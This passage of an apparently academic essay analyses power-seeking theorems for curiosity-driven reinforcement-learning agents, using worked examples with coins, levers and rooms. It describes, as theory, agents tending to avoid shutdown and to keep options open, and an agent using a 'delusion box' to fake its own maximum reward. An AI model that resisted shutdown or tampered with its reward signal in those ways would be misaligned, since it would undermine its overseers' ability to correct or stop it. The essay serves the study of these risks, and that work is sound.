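Resets do better because the bonus never fades permanently. With four trips per episode, alternating between the rooms earns 3.41 per episode and always entering A earns 2.78, and that difference persists in the long-run averages. A fixed horizon can preserve it too, but only if the final state gives the episode's total again at every later step. If the bonus stops when the episode ends, every average is zero.

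For information gain, the result depends on the form of the reward. At any discount rate below 1, rewarding the gain leads to the same choices as rewarding the agent at each step for how little uncertainty remains. In the long run, however, the gain averages 0 under every policy, whereas the reward for low uncertainty averages 0 for an agent that looks under the cup and −1 for one that never does. The second form therefore ranks looking above never looking, but it does not distinguish between looking at once and looking after a thousand steps. It also cannot rank the policies in the 2-bit example, where every policy eventually resolves the same amount of uncertainty on average.

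The version for complete histories avoids most of these problems because it compares the total utilities of finitely many histories, without using cycles or averages. If the agent has a fixed number of steps and its record either leaves out actions or stops at shutdown, none of the objections above defeats this version.

Only the discounted results apply to an agent that runs indefinitely with lifelong counts. They do not establish a general tendency to avoid shutdown, because shutdown keeps the agent in one state forever, and a working agent cannot replicate that while its record keeps growing. But if a switched-off agent earns nothing, the count bonus itself favours staying on at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because a working agent earns something on every visit.

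## Whether counts and beliefs keep the needed symmetry

The theorems apply only if one branch of the augmented process contains a copy of another, which can depend on which outcomes the augmented state distinguishes. A count table omits the order of events, and a belief omits everything that was not evidence about the environment. Either omission can remove a copy that exists among full histories, or create one that doesn't exist among them.

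### Seven records of three lever pulls

Suppose a robot chooses whether to stay on or switch off, and then chooses one of two levers three times (this example is not from any paper). If it stayed on, it starts on a platform, and each lever moves it to that lever's position. If it switched off, its program still sends three lever commands, but nothing moves. The reward depends only on the final record, and every record has a different reward.

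Every outcome here is certain, so we can find the share of the orbit in which staying on is optimal just by counting records, as we did with the two buttons earlier.

| What the record holds | Records after staying on | Records after switching off | Share of orbit favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Which positions the robot has visited | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Number of visits to each position | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
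| All observations in order | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Number of pulls of each lever from each position | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Number of pulls of each lever, kept separately for on and off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| All actions and observations in order | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The table of visits merges the sequences 1-1-2, 1-2-1 and 2-1-1, because each leaves two visits to position 1 and one to position 2. Eight sequences become four tables, and the share falls from 8/9 to 4/5. The table of lever pulls merges the same sequences and also has four versions for a working robot, but it has four for a switched-off robot as well, because it records commands that had no effect. The tendency to stay on therefore remains when a table leaves out the order of events, but disappears when the table also records commands that had no effect.

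In this example, the visit counts that Creus Castanyer and colleagues use give 4 records against 1, while full histories, as in a BAMDP, give 8 against 8. But Lidayan and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning algorithms typically keep only a lossy memory of the history. An algorithm that discards its useless commands therefore has a shorter record than the BAMDP in which we analyse it.

One can compute the total count bonus from the visit table or from any record below it in the list, so the bonus formula does not determine which record to use. The shares for those records range from 1/2 to 8/9.

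If we add the robot's last position to the visit table, as a full augmented state requires, staying on leads to six final states instead of four, and the share rises to 6/7. If we add it to the lever table, there are six final states against four. The actual share is then 3/5, but the general theorem guarantees only 1/2, because six outcomes can contain only one complete copy of the other four.

### A coin under a cup

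The robot with the levers knew in advance what every action would do. An agent's beliefs change only when it is uncertain, so chance affects how they change.

In the earlier example, a fair coin lies under a cup. Suppose the robot now either looks at it or switches off for good, then stays in its final state, and only that state's reward matters. Its final belief can be unsure, heads or tails. In that order, the probabilities are (1, 0, 0) if it switches off and (0, ½, ½) if it looks. Swapping labels only reorders these numbers, so it can't turn one list into the other, and neither option contains a copy of the other.

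Without a copy, the majority can go either way. The following table, again not from any paper, shows two orbits:

| Rewards for unsure, heads, tails | Value of switching off | Value of looking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Switch off |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | ½ | Look |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | ½ | Look |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Look |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | ½ | Switch off |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | ½ | Switch off |

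Looking wins by 2 to 1 if only one belief has reward 1, but switching off wins by the same margin if two beliefs do.

The reward (0, 1, 1) is the curiosity reward. It gives the robot 1 for each bit it knows about the coin, which equals the earlier reward for low uncertainty plus 1 in every state. It makes looking optimal, but most rewards in its orbit make switching off optimal, so a prediction based on the majority of the orbit would be wrong for this robot.

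For other rewards, call the three values a, b and c, from highest to lowest. If "unsure" has reward a, switching off is better, and if it has c, looking is better. If it has b, the better choice depends on whether b is above or below the average of a and c. Switching off is therefore better in 4 of the 6 permutations when b is above that average, and looking is better in 4 when b is below it.

With independent uniform rewards, each choice is optimal with probability one half. If each belief instead has reward 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, looking is strictly better with probability 0.171 and switching off with probability 0.099. If the probability of a 1 is 0.9, the two figures are swapped. Looking is more likely to be better when rewards are rare because it gives the robot two chances to find one, whereas when rewards are common it mainly adds a risk of missing one.

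### States that play no part in the choice

The final beliefs are not the only states in the augmented process. The robot also has a starting state, where it is on and unsure, and the theorems permute that state's reward along with the others. With a reward of 0 at the start, the curiosity reward has two 1s and two 0s, so its orbit has six members:

| States with reward 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|
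| Heads and tails | Look |
| Start and heads | Look |
| Start and tails | Look |
| Off and heads | Switch off |
| Off and tails | Switch off |
| Start and off | Switch off |

Looking and switching off are now each better in three members of the orbit. If we add another state with reward 0, such as a corridor the robot passes through before reaching the cup, the orbit has ten members. Looking is better in five, switching off is better in four, and they tie in one. The choice between looking and switching off is the same in all three versions, but the majority has moved from switching off to looking.

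The lack of a copy makes this possible. Suppose the robot can also wait beside the cup forever without looking. Waiting leads to one state with certainty, just as switching off does, so the two can swap places. Corollary 6.14, which requires a second state where the agent can stay, now applies. In the last of the six cases listed, waiting at the start also earns 1, so that case becomes a tie and staying on leads by 3 to 2.

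The theorem therefore applies because the robot can choose to remain ignorant, an option that its curiosity reward never makes optimal.

### Learning is always a gamble

The mismatch between looking and switching off is an example of a general constraint. As shown earlier, the average of the agent's possible new beliefs, weighted by its own forecasts, equals its current belief. So if an action is certain to lead to one particular belief, it must be the belief the agent already has. Any step from which the agent might learn something has at least two possible results, and the agent can't choose between them.

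The caterpillar's first bite of the bush is such a step, and Lidayan and colleagues represent it as a random transition.

A plan that involves no learning can match one that does, but only if it has its own source of chance. Suppose a robot tosses a coin it knows to be fair, goes to one of two positions depending on the result, and stays there, so that each position has probability ½. This plan exactly matches looking under the cup, although it gives no information about any unknown feature of the environment.

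A faulty sensor can also have the same list of probabilities as a perfect one. If a sensor reads a fair coin correctly 90% of the time, each of its two readings has probability ½, as with a perfect sensor. But a reading leaves the robot 90% confident and yields about 0.53 bits on average, against 1 bit for a perfect sensor.

Such differences do not affect whether the copy condition holds, because beliefs serve only as labels in it. The condition compares the probabilities of reaching different states, regardless of what the agent knows in them.

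### Experiments that match

The required copy does exist in some choices between experiments. Suppose a left door leads to a fair coin, X, under a cup, and a right door leads to two other fair coins, Y and Z, each under its own cup. The robot can go through one door and lift one cup, and then it stays in its final state. This example is not from any paper either.

There are six final beliefs, two for each coin. If we swap "X is heads" with "Y is heads" and "X is tails" with "Y is tails", looking at X becomes looking at Y. The right-hand options therefore contain a copy of the left-hand one. No other options share states with them, so Theorem 6.13 applies, and an agent maximising average reward tends to go right. The reverse relation fails because looking at Z has no counterpart on the left.

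The lottery version by Turner and Tadepalli gives a stronger guarantee. We can swap X with either Y or Z and leave the other alone. Each swap maps the full set of options onto itself, so going right is at least as good in at least two thirds of every orbit.

The curiosity reward is the same for every final belief, because each contains one bit of new information. The theorem's conditions all hold, but this agent would be indifferent between the doors.

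If the robot can lift Y, Z or both, the right door offers up to two bits, so the curiosity reward favours it. The robot can still lift Y and stop, so the copy of X remains and Theorem 6.13 still applies. But the two-thirds guarantee no longer follows. One plan is to lift Y, then lift Z only if Y shows heads. If we swap the labels for X with those for "Y seen, Z unseen", this plan becomes a lottery that ends half the time behind the left door and half the time behind the right. No plan available to the robot does that, so the swap doesn't map the set of options onto itself.

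If the robot has to lift both Y and Z, the copy disappears. The right door then leads to four beliefs with probability ¼ each, and the left door to two with probability ½ each. If one of the six beliefs has reward 1 and the others have 0, the right door is better in four of the six possible cases. If one has reward 0 and the others have 1, the left door is better in four of the six. The robot still learns twice as much by choosing the right door, but the theorem no longer applies because the robot can't stop after one coin.

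One branch contains a copy of another only if it offers a matching experiment for each experiment in the other branch. The results must have the same probabilities, and each result must leave the agent with matching choices. A single swap of labels must also work for all the experiments at once. These conditions don't depend on how much the agent learns.

### What a summary merges

Replacing histories with a summary can create a match that the histories lack. Suppose a robot tosses a coin of unknown bias three times, and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. All heads and all tails each have probability ¼, while each of the six mixed sequences has probability 1/12. The robot's belief about the bias depends only on the number of heads, and each number from 0 to 3 has probability ¼. The four possible beliefs therefore match the four results of looking at a fair four-sided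 die under a cup, although the eight sequences do not.

A summary can also destroy a match. Three tosses of a coin known to be fair give eight sequences, each with probability 1/8, which match the results of looking at a hidden eight-sided die. But if the robot records only the number of heads, the four possible counts have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which no longer match the die's.

### How experience affects the symmetry

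Turner and colleagues expect many environments to contain suitable copies because they are spatially regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run options divide into three similar sets, one for each room. Adding counts or beliefs to the state affects this regularity in different ways.

Suppose the robot in the building with rooms A and B has visited A three times and B never. Its next visit to A earns a bonus of 0.5, and its next visit to B earns 1. Either visit raises one count by one, and the robot's later choices have the same structure. We can pair the state after i more visits to A and j more to B with the state after j more to A and i more to B. The options that start with A and those that start with B are therefore copies of each other, although the bonuses differ.

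Capping the counts can break this pairing. If the cap is 3 and A's count has reached it but B's has not, another visit to A leaves the table unchanged, while a visit to B changes it. A cap makes the process finite, as the theorems require, but it may remove a symmetry that they also require.

Beliefs lose the symmetry even without a cap. Suppose each of the two rooms, A and B, contains a fair coin under a cup. At first, the rooms offer matching experiments. Once the robot has seen the coin in A, it knows what it would see by looking there again, but not what it would see in B. When the robot has nothing left to learn, only the symmetries of the physical environment remain.

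### Symmetry when the agent cannot see everything

*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses symmetry for a different purpose, to let a robot reuse what it has learned in one situation when it meets a rotated version. In one task, the robot faces a chest with two drawers, one of which is locked. The camera image doesn't show which, so the robot has to try one.

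They consider a relabelling g of states, actions and observations, such as a rotation of the scene. Their definition requires four things to stay the same under g: the transition probabilities, the rewards, the observation probabilities and the initial belief. They then prove that

Q*(gh, ga) = Q*(h, a),

where Q*(h, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn if it takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. At least one optimal policy also turns its actions in the same way as the history.

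The requirement on the initial belief matters most here. If the robot initially thinks the left drawer is more likely to be locked, the two drawers are not equivalent, even if the chest is symmetrical.

The definition by Nguyen and colleagues can supply copies if we drop its condition on rewards. The other three conditions ensure that every plan has a mirrored plan whose histories have the same probabilities. This step is a short extension of their setting, not one of their theorems. Before the robot has touched either drawer, a half-turn that exchanges them leaves its history unchanged, so the plans that start with one drawer are copies of the plans that start with the other. After the robot has tried the left drawer, the half-turn pairs that history with one in which it tried the right drawer, so the half-turn no longer relates two options within a single decision.

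If we keep the condition on rewards, starting with either drawer is equally good, so exact symmetry alone never produces a preference. The tendency in the power-seeking theorems comes from permuting the rewards and from one branch having extra options.

*MIRROR* (2026) also defines "observable symmetry", which researchers can look for in recorded data. The data have this symmetry if relabelling the observations and actions leaves the distribution of single steps unchanged. Each step consists of an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward.

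That test is not enough to show that beliefs have the same symmetry. Imagine two cups, one over a coin that stays put and the other over a coin that a machine tosses again after each look. The robot sees a closed cup before every look. Over many episodes, any single look under either cup is equally likely to show heads or tails. But within an episode, the undisturbed coin always shows the same side, so after one look at it the robot knows what it will see there next, while the other coin remains unpredictable.

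### When the match is only approximate

Real environments rarely contain exact copies. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) notes that if every state in an MDP can be mirrored, a mirrored action is guaranteed to be optimal in the mirrored state. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of long-run outcomes to future work.

A modest extension of their pairing argument covers some of these cases. The derivation below is not taken from any paper. Let small(r) and large(r) be the values of the best lottery in each of two branches under reward r, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Suppose the swap φ turns each lottery in the smaller branch into something close to a lottery in the larger one, so that moving at most a share ε of the probability makes them identical. Moving that much probability changes the expected reward by at most εD. Therefore

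large(φr) ≥ small(r) − εD

and, because swapping twice restores r,

large(r) ≥ small(φr) − εD.

Together, these give

large(φr) − small(φr) ≥ small(r) − large(r) − 2εD.

If the smaller branch leads by more than 2εD under r, the larger branch therefore leads under φr. φ maps different rewards to different rewards, and D is the same throughout an orbit. So each orbit contains at least as many rewards that favour the larger branch as rewards that favour the smaller one by more than 2εD. More rewards can favour the smaller branch overall only if some of them favour it by 2εD or less.

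In the earlier example, the agent slips from L1 to L2 once in 10,000 attempts, so it spends about 0.01% of its time at L2. With average reward, ε is therefore about 0.0001, and the result covers every reward that favours left by more than 0.02% of the range of rewards. This supports Turner's suspicion that a weaker conclusion would survive such a small change.

The coin example shows where the result stops being useful. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the coin shows heads. Looking then has probabilities (0, 0.99, 0.01), which is close to a certain outcome, so ε is 0.01. The orbits of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) still split 2 to 1 in opposite directions, but in each orbit one of the two members on the larger side has a lead of only 0.01. If we ignore leads of 0.02 or less, both orbits are evenly balanced. For a fair coin, ε is ½, so 2εD equals D. No lead can be larger than D, so the result is uninformative.

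Small differences can also add up. If a slip has probability 0.0001 per step and is irreversible, the time after the slip has about 1% of the total discounted weight at γ = 0.99, but half of it at γ = 0.9999. With average reward, the time after the slip has all the weight, because the slip eventually happens.

A robot that gets a clear view of the coin can't go back to being unsure, assuming it doesn't forget. Suppose the robot waits beside the cup, and at each step a draught has a 0.0001 chance of lifting the cup. At γ = 0.99, waiting is still nearly a copy of switching off. With average reward, waiting has the same long-run outcomes as looking, so it is no longer a copy of switching off, and the orbit of the curiosity reward is back to 3 against 3.

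## Which rewards are being counted

Suppose three fair coins lie under three cups. A robot is unsure about each coin, sure of heads or sure of tails, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible beliefs. A simple curiosity reward gives it 1 for each coin it knows, so one belief earns 0, six earn 1, twelve earn 2 and eight earn 3. The orbit of this reward contains every way of assigning those 27 numbers to the 27 beliefs, about 783 billion in all. (This count and the other worked examples in this section are not from any paper, except where the text names one.)

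Only one member of the orbit increases every time the robot learns what another coin shows. Going from knowing nothing to knowing every coin takes three steps, and the list contains only four different values, so a reward that rises at every step has to be 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Some of the other members give the highest reward for believing that the first coin shows heads, and others give it for knowing nothing.

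When the augmented process contains the right copies, the theorems describe how the reward functions in an orbit like this one divide between two choices. It isn't obvious that we can infer anything from this about the one reward function a designer would build.

### What a permutation says about an agent

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) considers two ways to read a claim about most permutations. On the internal reading, the claim describes how a particular agent will behave. But an agent maximises expected reward given its own beliefs about the reward. Those beliefs already include any uncertainty about which reward it has, so permuting the beliefs adds nothing to its decision. A robot that earns 1 per known coin has no such uncertainty.

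On an external reading, the claim is that the designers or the environment could easily have differed enough to give the agent something like a permuted reward. Thorstad objects that this assumes almost nothing about designers, an approach he calls "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Assuming that they use no judgment shows us at most that they should use it. He allows that choosing the right reward may be hard, but says this needs a separate argument.

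In his 2026 paper, Thorstad calls talk of permuted values "motivationally inert" and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to permute the four values, and 18 of them make a crime the best action. Listing more crimes would raise that share but would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

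In one respect, curiosity bonuses support Thorstad's argument more clearly than his own case does. His case relies on the disputable claim that capable agents will learn reasonable values from imperfect training, whereas we can see what a curiosity bonus rewards by reading its formula.

The likely mistakes in such a formula aren't permutations either. For one coin, the rewards for being unsure, sure of heads and sure of tails are (0, 1, 1). A programmer who gets the sign wrong produces (0, −1, −1), which has only one high value. Every permutation of the original has two, so this mistake is outside the orbit. To produce a member of the orbit such as (1, 0, 1), the programmer would have to reward the robot for being unsure or sure of tails, but not for being sure of heads.

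On this view, orbit counting has no bearing on curious agents. The earlier example of the coin under a cup supports this, since the curiosity reward favoured looking while most rewards in that reward's orbit favoured switching off.

Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. His objection to permutations also applies equally to the claim that agents mildly tend to keep options open.

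In another criticism, *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts random goals and finds that they bias an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that offer more choices later. The bias against chance can work against learning. Suppose a robot can switch off, wait without looking, or look at a fair coin, and the reward of each final state is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Looking is then best about 30% of the time, and each of the other two about 35%, whereas the curiosity reward always favours looking. Looking leads to one of two equally likely final states, so its expected reward is the average of two draws, which is less likely to be very high than a single draw.

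### Three families of rewards

Thorstad's objection is strongest when the count includes every reward on the augmented states, but the count can also be limited to a smaller family of rewards. A robot that ends up in room A or room B, and is either unsure how a coin landed, sure of heads, or sure of tails, has six possible final augmented states.

The family of all rewards contains every way of assigning numbers to those six states. It includes rewards for knowing about the coin and a reward for being in room A while believing heads.

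The family of carried-over rewards contains every reward that depends only on the physical state. Room A then earns the same amount whatever the robot believes, so the family excludes curiosity bonuses. It is also not closed under permutations of augmented states, meaning that permuting a member can produce a reward outside the family. For example, a reward of 1 for room A and 0 for room B gives 1 to three of the six augmented states. There are 20 ways to place three 1s, but only two of them give each room the same reward under every belief. Swapping the two rooms for every belief at once does keep a reward in the family. Turner relied on this family when he argued that an action log need not affect how often an agent avoids shutdown.

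The family of curiosity rewards contains only rewards for knowing things, and they differ in which knowledge they reward. One might mostly reward knowledge of the coin, and another knowledge of what is in a drawer. A permutation here swaps the topics the robot is rewarded for knowing about, so it never rewards ignorance.

Learning has a different role in each family. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Free information never narrows that range, because the agent can ignore the information and act as it would have without it. The paper relates this to Good's theorem, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

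For example, suppose the coin determines which of two buttons opens a hatch in another room. The robot has to press one button and can't see what the hatch does. If it doesn't look at the coin, either button has an even chance of opening the hatch. If it looks, it can choose whether the hatch opens. Every carried-over reward that differs between an open hatch and a shut one therefore favours looking.

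The argument fails once the outcome includes the robot's belief. A robot that has seen the coin can still press the same button, but it can't end up unsure. Some rewards on the augmented states are high when the hatch is open and the robot is unsure, and those can favour not looking. If the six combinations of hatch and belief have independent uniform rewards, looking is better with probability 11/15, or about 73%. A curiosity reward with a positive weight on the coin doesn't depend on the hatch and always favours looking.

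*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Being clear about this helps with curiosity, because looking at the coin is a means of controlling the hatch under a carried-over reward but achieves the goal itself under a curiosity reward. In that case, the means are things like a working camera or access to the cup.

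### What POWER measures in each family

POWER averages over rewards, so its meaning depends on which rewards we include. Suppose a workshop has three places where a robot can stay, but nothing for it to learn. A reading room has one place to stay, where the robot can open one of three sealed notes, each giving the result of a different fair coin toss. In either room, the robot then remains in its final state.

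The table gives POWER at the door of each room as γ approaches 1. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, except for the curiosity rewards. For those, the coins' weights are independent and uniform, and the robot's reward is the weight of the coin it knows about.

| Family | Workshop | Reading room |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards on augmented states | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Carried-over physical rewards | 0.75 | 0.5 |
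| Curiosity rewards | 0 | 0.75 |

The workshop's 0.75 is the expected maximum of three draws. If all rewards are counted, each note is worth the average of two draws, because the robot can't choose which result it will read, and the expected maximum of three such averages is 0.675. Under a carried-over reward, opening a note doesn't affect the reward, so the reading room is worth a single draw. Under a curiosity reward, the workshop is worth nothing and the robot opens the note with the largest weight.

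POWER over all rewards therefore measures how well the robot can reach various combinations of places and beliefs. POWER over carried-over rewards measures how well it can achieve physical goals, which is closest to what people usually mean by power. POWER over curiosity rewards measures how well it can satisfy different curiosities, and a robot can score highly without being able to move anything.

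Thorstad makes a similar point about POWER in general, noting that an agent could seek it to drink green tea or save the whales. Even if a theorem showed that curious agents tend to seek POWER, it would not settle whether they seek control over anything or anyone.

### Retargetability within a family

Turner and Tadepalli stated their main theorem in a form that can apply to a restricted set Θ of parameters, such as reward functions or weights. Θ doesn't have to contain every permutation of its members. The orbit of a parameter θ inside Θ consists of the permutations of θ that belong to Θ.

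Now let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in A under the parameter θ. We can say that θ favours A if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ). The decision procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit inside Θ, we can find n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for all members θ and θ′ that favour A:

1. Each φᵢθ favours B.
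2. Each φᵢθ belongs to Θ.
3. φᵢθ and φⱼθ′ are different whenever i and j are different.

By the theorem, every orbit inside Θ has at least n times as many members that favour B as favour A. The proof uses permutations to produce n members that favour B from each member that favours A. No member is counted twice, because Condition 3 prevents two different permutations from producing the same member, and a single permutation never turns two different members into the same one. This gives the same n/(n + 1) bound as the version for lotteries.

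Condition 2 partly answers Thorstad, because it lets us count only rewards that someone might plausibly write. But if Θ contains just one curiosity formula, there is nothing to permute. The theorem doesn't apply if that formula favours A, and it adds nothing to what we already knew if the formula favours B. We can learn something from counting only if the rewards in Θ vary.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate such variation with *Montezuma's Revenge*. They consider a reward that depends only on the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. Each type of item has its own weight, so permuting the four weights changes how much each type is worth. A player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. A player who explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key.

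Assume the weights are positive and all different. The paper argues that if a learning algorithm can find the sword but its trained agent stays in the first room, the key must have a larger weight than the sword. Swapping those two weights then makes the agent leave for the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable away from the first room.

But this swap matters only for an algorithm that sometimes collects just one item. An optimal player who can collect both the key and the sword always leaves, because positive weights make the two together worth more than the key alone.

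The swap has no effect on DQN, which never leaves the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, to be much easier to retarget. This part of their paper is a semi-formal argument about what the algorithms could learn and includes no experiment with swapped weights.

They also speculate that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, so that most settings would train agents that seek power. Thorstad (2024) replies that this claim goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument. That seems right, since the theorem shows how choices are distributed within Θ, but not that training produces agents whose goals vary in the same way.

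### Rewards built from features

Turner himself has called it unrealistic to assume that a designer might specify any permutation of a reward. In practice, designers reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most permutations of such a reward would be far too complicated, with high values for some states and low values for others and no simple rule behind them. He therefore also considered rewards of the form

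R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + αₙfₙ(s),

where each f is a feature of the state and each α is its weight. The count then covers permutations of the weights.

Restricting which rewards are counted can make the result stronger. In one of Turner's examples, there are two final states on the left and three on the right, which guarantees only that going right is at least as good in half of each orbit. But if the reward depends only on the shape marked on the final state, with a triangle on the left and a circle or a star on the right, then going right is at least as good in two thirds of each orbit of weights on the shapes.

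The choice of features can also weaken the result. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", swapping their weights reverses the preference, so the orbit contains as many reward functions that favor death as favor survival, however many states a living agent can reach.

Sometimes the required symmetry is missing altogether. Suppose the features are an agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). Exchanging the two coordinates doesn't turn one side into the other, even though the sides look like mirror images. If both weights are −1, going left is best, and swapping the weights doesn't change that.

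Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry among states to carry over to the features. The condition is that swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features.

The signs of the weights matter too, because no permutation can change them. Turner imagines training an agent to play *StarCraft II* for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. The agent learns to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative, but if one is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can.

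### Curiosity about different facts

Curiosity rewards have this form if their features measure what the agent knows. Suppose there are three independent yes-or-no facts, and the robot initially considers both answers equally likely for each. Let kᵢ(b) be the number of bits that belief b contains about fact i, which is 0 before the robot learns the fact and 1 afterwards. The reward is

R(b) = w₁k₁(b) + w₂k₂(b) + w₃k₃(b),

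with positive weights. Every member of this family pays the robot for learning any of the three facts, but by different amounts.

The left door reveals fact 1. The right door lets the robot learn either fact 2 or fact 3, but not both. Each door takes the same amount of time. The left door is therefore worth w₁ and the right door is worth the larger of w₂ and w₃. If the weights are 5, 3 and 1 in some order, the possibilities are:

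| w₁, w₂, w₃ | Left door | Right door | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 3 | Left |
| 5, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 | Left |
| 3, 5, 1 | 3 | 5 | Right |
| 3, 1, 5 | 3 | 5 | Right |
| 1, 5, 3 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 5 | Right |

Right is better in 4 of the 6 permutations. The same is true of any three different weights, because the largest is on fact 1 in only 2 of the 6. If two facts tie for the largest weight, the orbit has three members, and right is better in one and equally good in the other two.

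The theorem by Turner and Tadepalli gives the same bound. Let Θ be the set of all positive weights, let φ₁ swap the weights of facts 1 and 2, and let φ₂ swap those of facts 1 and 3. If the left door is better, fact 1 has the largest weight. Either swap moves that weight behind the right door, so the right door becomes better, which satisfies condition 1. The weights are still positive, which satisfies condition 2. The largest weight is on fact 2 after φ₁ and on fact 3 after φ₂, so the two swaps never produce the same result, which satisfies condition 3. With n = 2, the bound is 2/3.

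The layout matches the earlier example, where coin X was behind the left door and coins Y and Z were behind the right. The unweighted curiosity reward made the robot indifferent, so the theorem's conclusion described rewards for arbitrary beliefs. With weights, the conclusion describes curious agents that care about different things.

In the coin example, the larger family lost the two-thirds guarantee when the robot had to look at both coins behind the right door, because no copy remained. The smaller family also restores this guarantee. With weighted facts, the right door is worth w₂ + w₃, so left is better only if w₁ is larger than that sum. Swapping w₁ with either of the other weights then makes right better.

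However, the majority can reverse if the right door takes one more step. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the weights are 10, 9.5 and 1. The right door is then worth 0.9 times the larger of its two weights, which is at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The left door is worth more whenever fact 1 has a weight of 10 or 9.5, which happens in 4 of the 6 permutations.

If switching off teaches the robot nothing and it can still learn at least one fact by staying on, it prefers staying on under every set of positive weights, so we don't need to count rewards within this family. Once it knows all three facts, it has no preference between staying on and switching off.

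### When no fact is favoured in advance

The two-thirds result becomes a prediction only if each order of the weights is equally likely. If there is an 80% chance that the largest weight is on fact 1, the robot has an 80% chance of preferring the left door, even though two-thirds of the orbit still favours the right door.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes a similar assumption when it defines randomly generated goals. It requires every permutation of the utilities to be equally likely and every region of possible utility functions to have positive probability. A family of only curiosity rewards fails the second requirement because it leaves out most utility functions over beliefs. The paper's results on random goals therefore don't cover this family, and the three-fact example needs its own assumption about the weights.

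The facts must also be equally informative. If fact 1 has eight equally likely answers, learning it provides 3 bits and the left door is worth 3w₁. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the left door is then worth more in 4 of the 6 permutations, so a branch with more facts to learn can be worth less than one with a single, more informative fact.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't explicitly list weights for different facts, but their design can have a similar effect. In E3B, the encoder determines which differences between images count as new. The three-network method described earlier learns features that help it infer the agent's actions. These features probably emphasise things the agent can control, so facts about a distant object may have almost no weight. Weighting facts through design is a more realistic model of how curious agents differ than permuting beliefs, but it also suggests that designers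 and training methods favour some facts.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model, treats instrumental convergence as conditional. It concludes that recent philosophical critiques do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". For curiosity bonuses, meeting that burden would require measuring which facts earn the largest bonuses from real encoders and prediction networks, and whether those facts tend to be found along the branch with more options.

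## What curious agents do, in proofs and experiments

If we know the formula for a curiosity bonus, we can skip the counting and work out which policy earns the most. Researchers have done this for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Some results suggest that curious agents protect themselves and keep their options open, while others show them walking into traps or giving up control.

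### Agents that only seek knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments, each a computer program that turns actions into observations. Every observation rules out the programs that would have produced a different one.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give this agent the utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs still consistent with the history h. With eight equally likely programs, a history that leaves four has utility −1/2, and a history that leaves only one has utility −1/8. The agent maximises the utility of the history it will have a fixed number of steps from now. Its utility function over histories is fixed, so it is a recast curiosity reward of the kind described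 earlier.

Rewarding an agent for improbable histories works badly in a noisy world. Ten tosses of a fair coin make the agent's history 1,024 times less probable, even if the agent already knew that the coin was fair. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that such an agent gets distracted by noise instead of finding out which environment it is in. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rewarding the negative logarithm of a history's probability is equivalent to rewarding information gain if every possible environment is deterministic, but not if some are random.

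In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) study an agent that maximizes expected information gain. They show that it does not treat noise as information, that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent stuck in a trap can learn little more, so avoiding traps increases its expected information gain.

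Ring and Orseau considered a different case, in which an agent has access to what they call a delusion box. The box lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive, as a robot might by holding a picture in front of its camera. An agent that receives its reward through its observations will use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it will do this once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner.

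The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, learns nothing about the outside world from the box's output, because it wrote the program that the box runs. Ring and Orseau argue that the best knowledge-seeking policy will not use the box constantly, because the box blocks observations that would rule out more of the programs that might describe the world.

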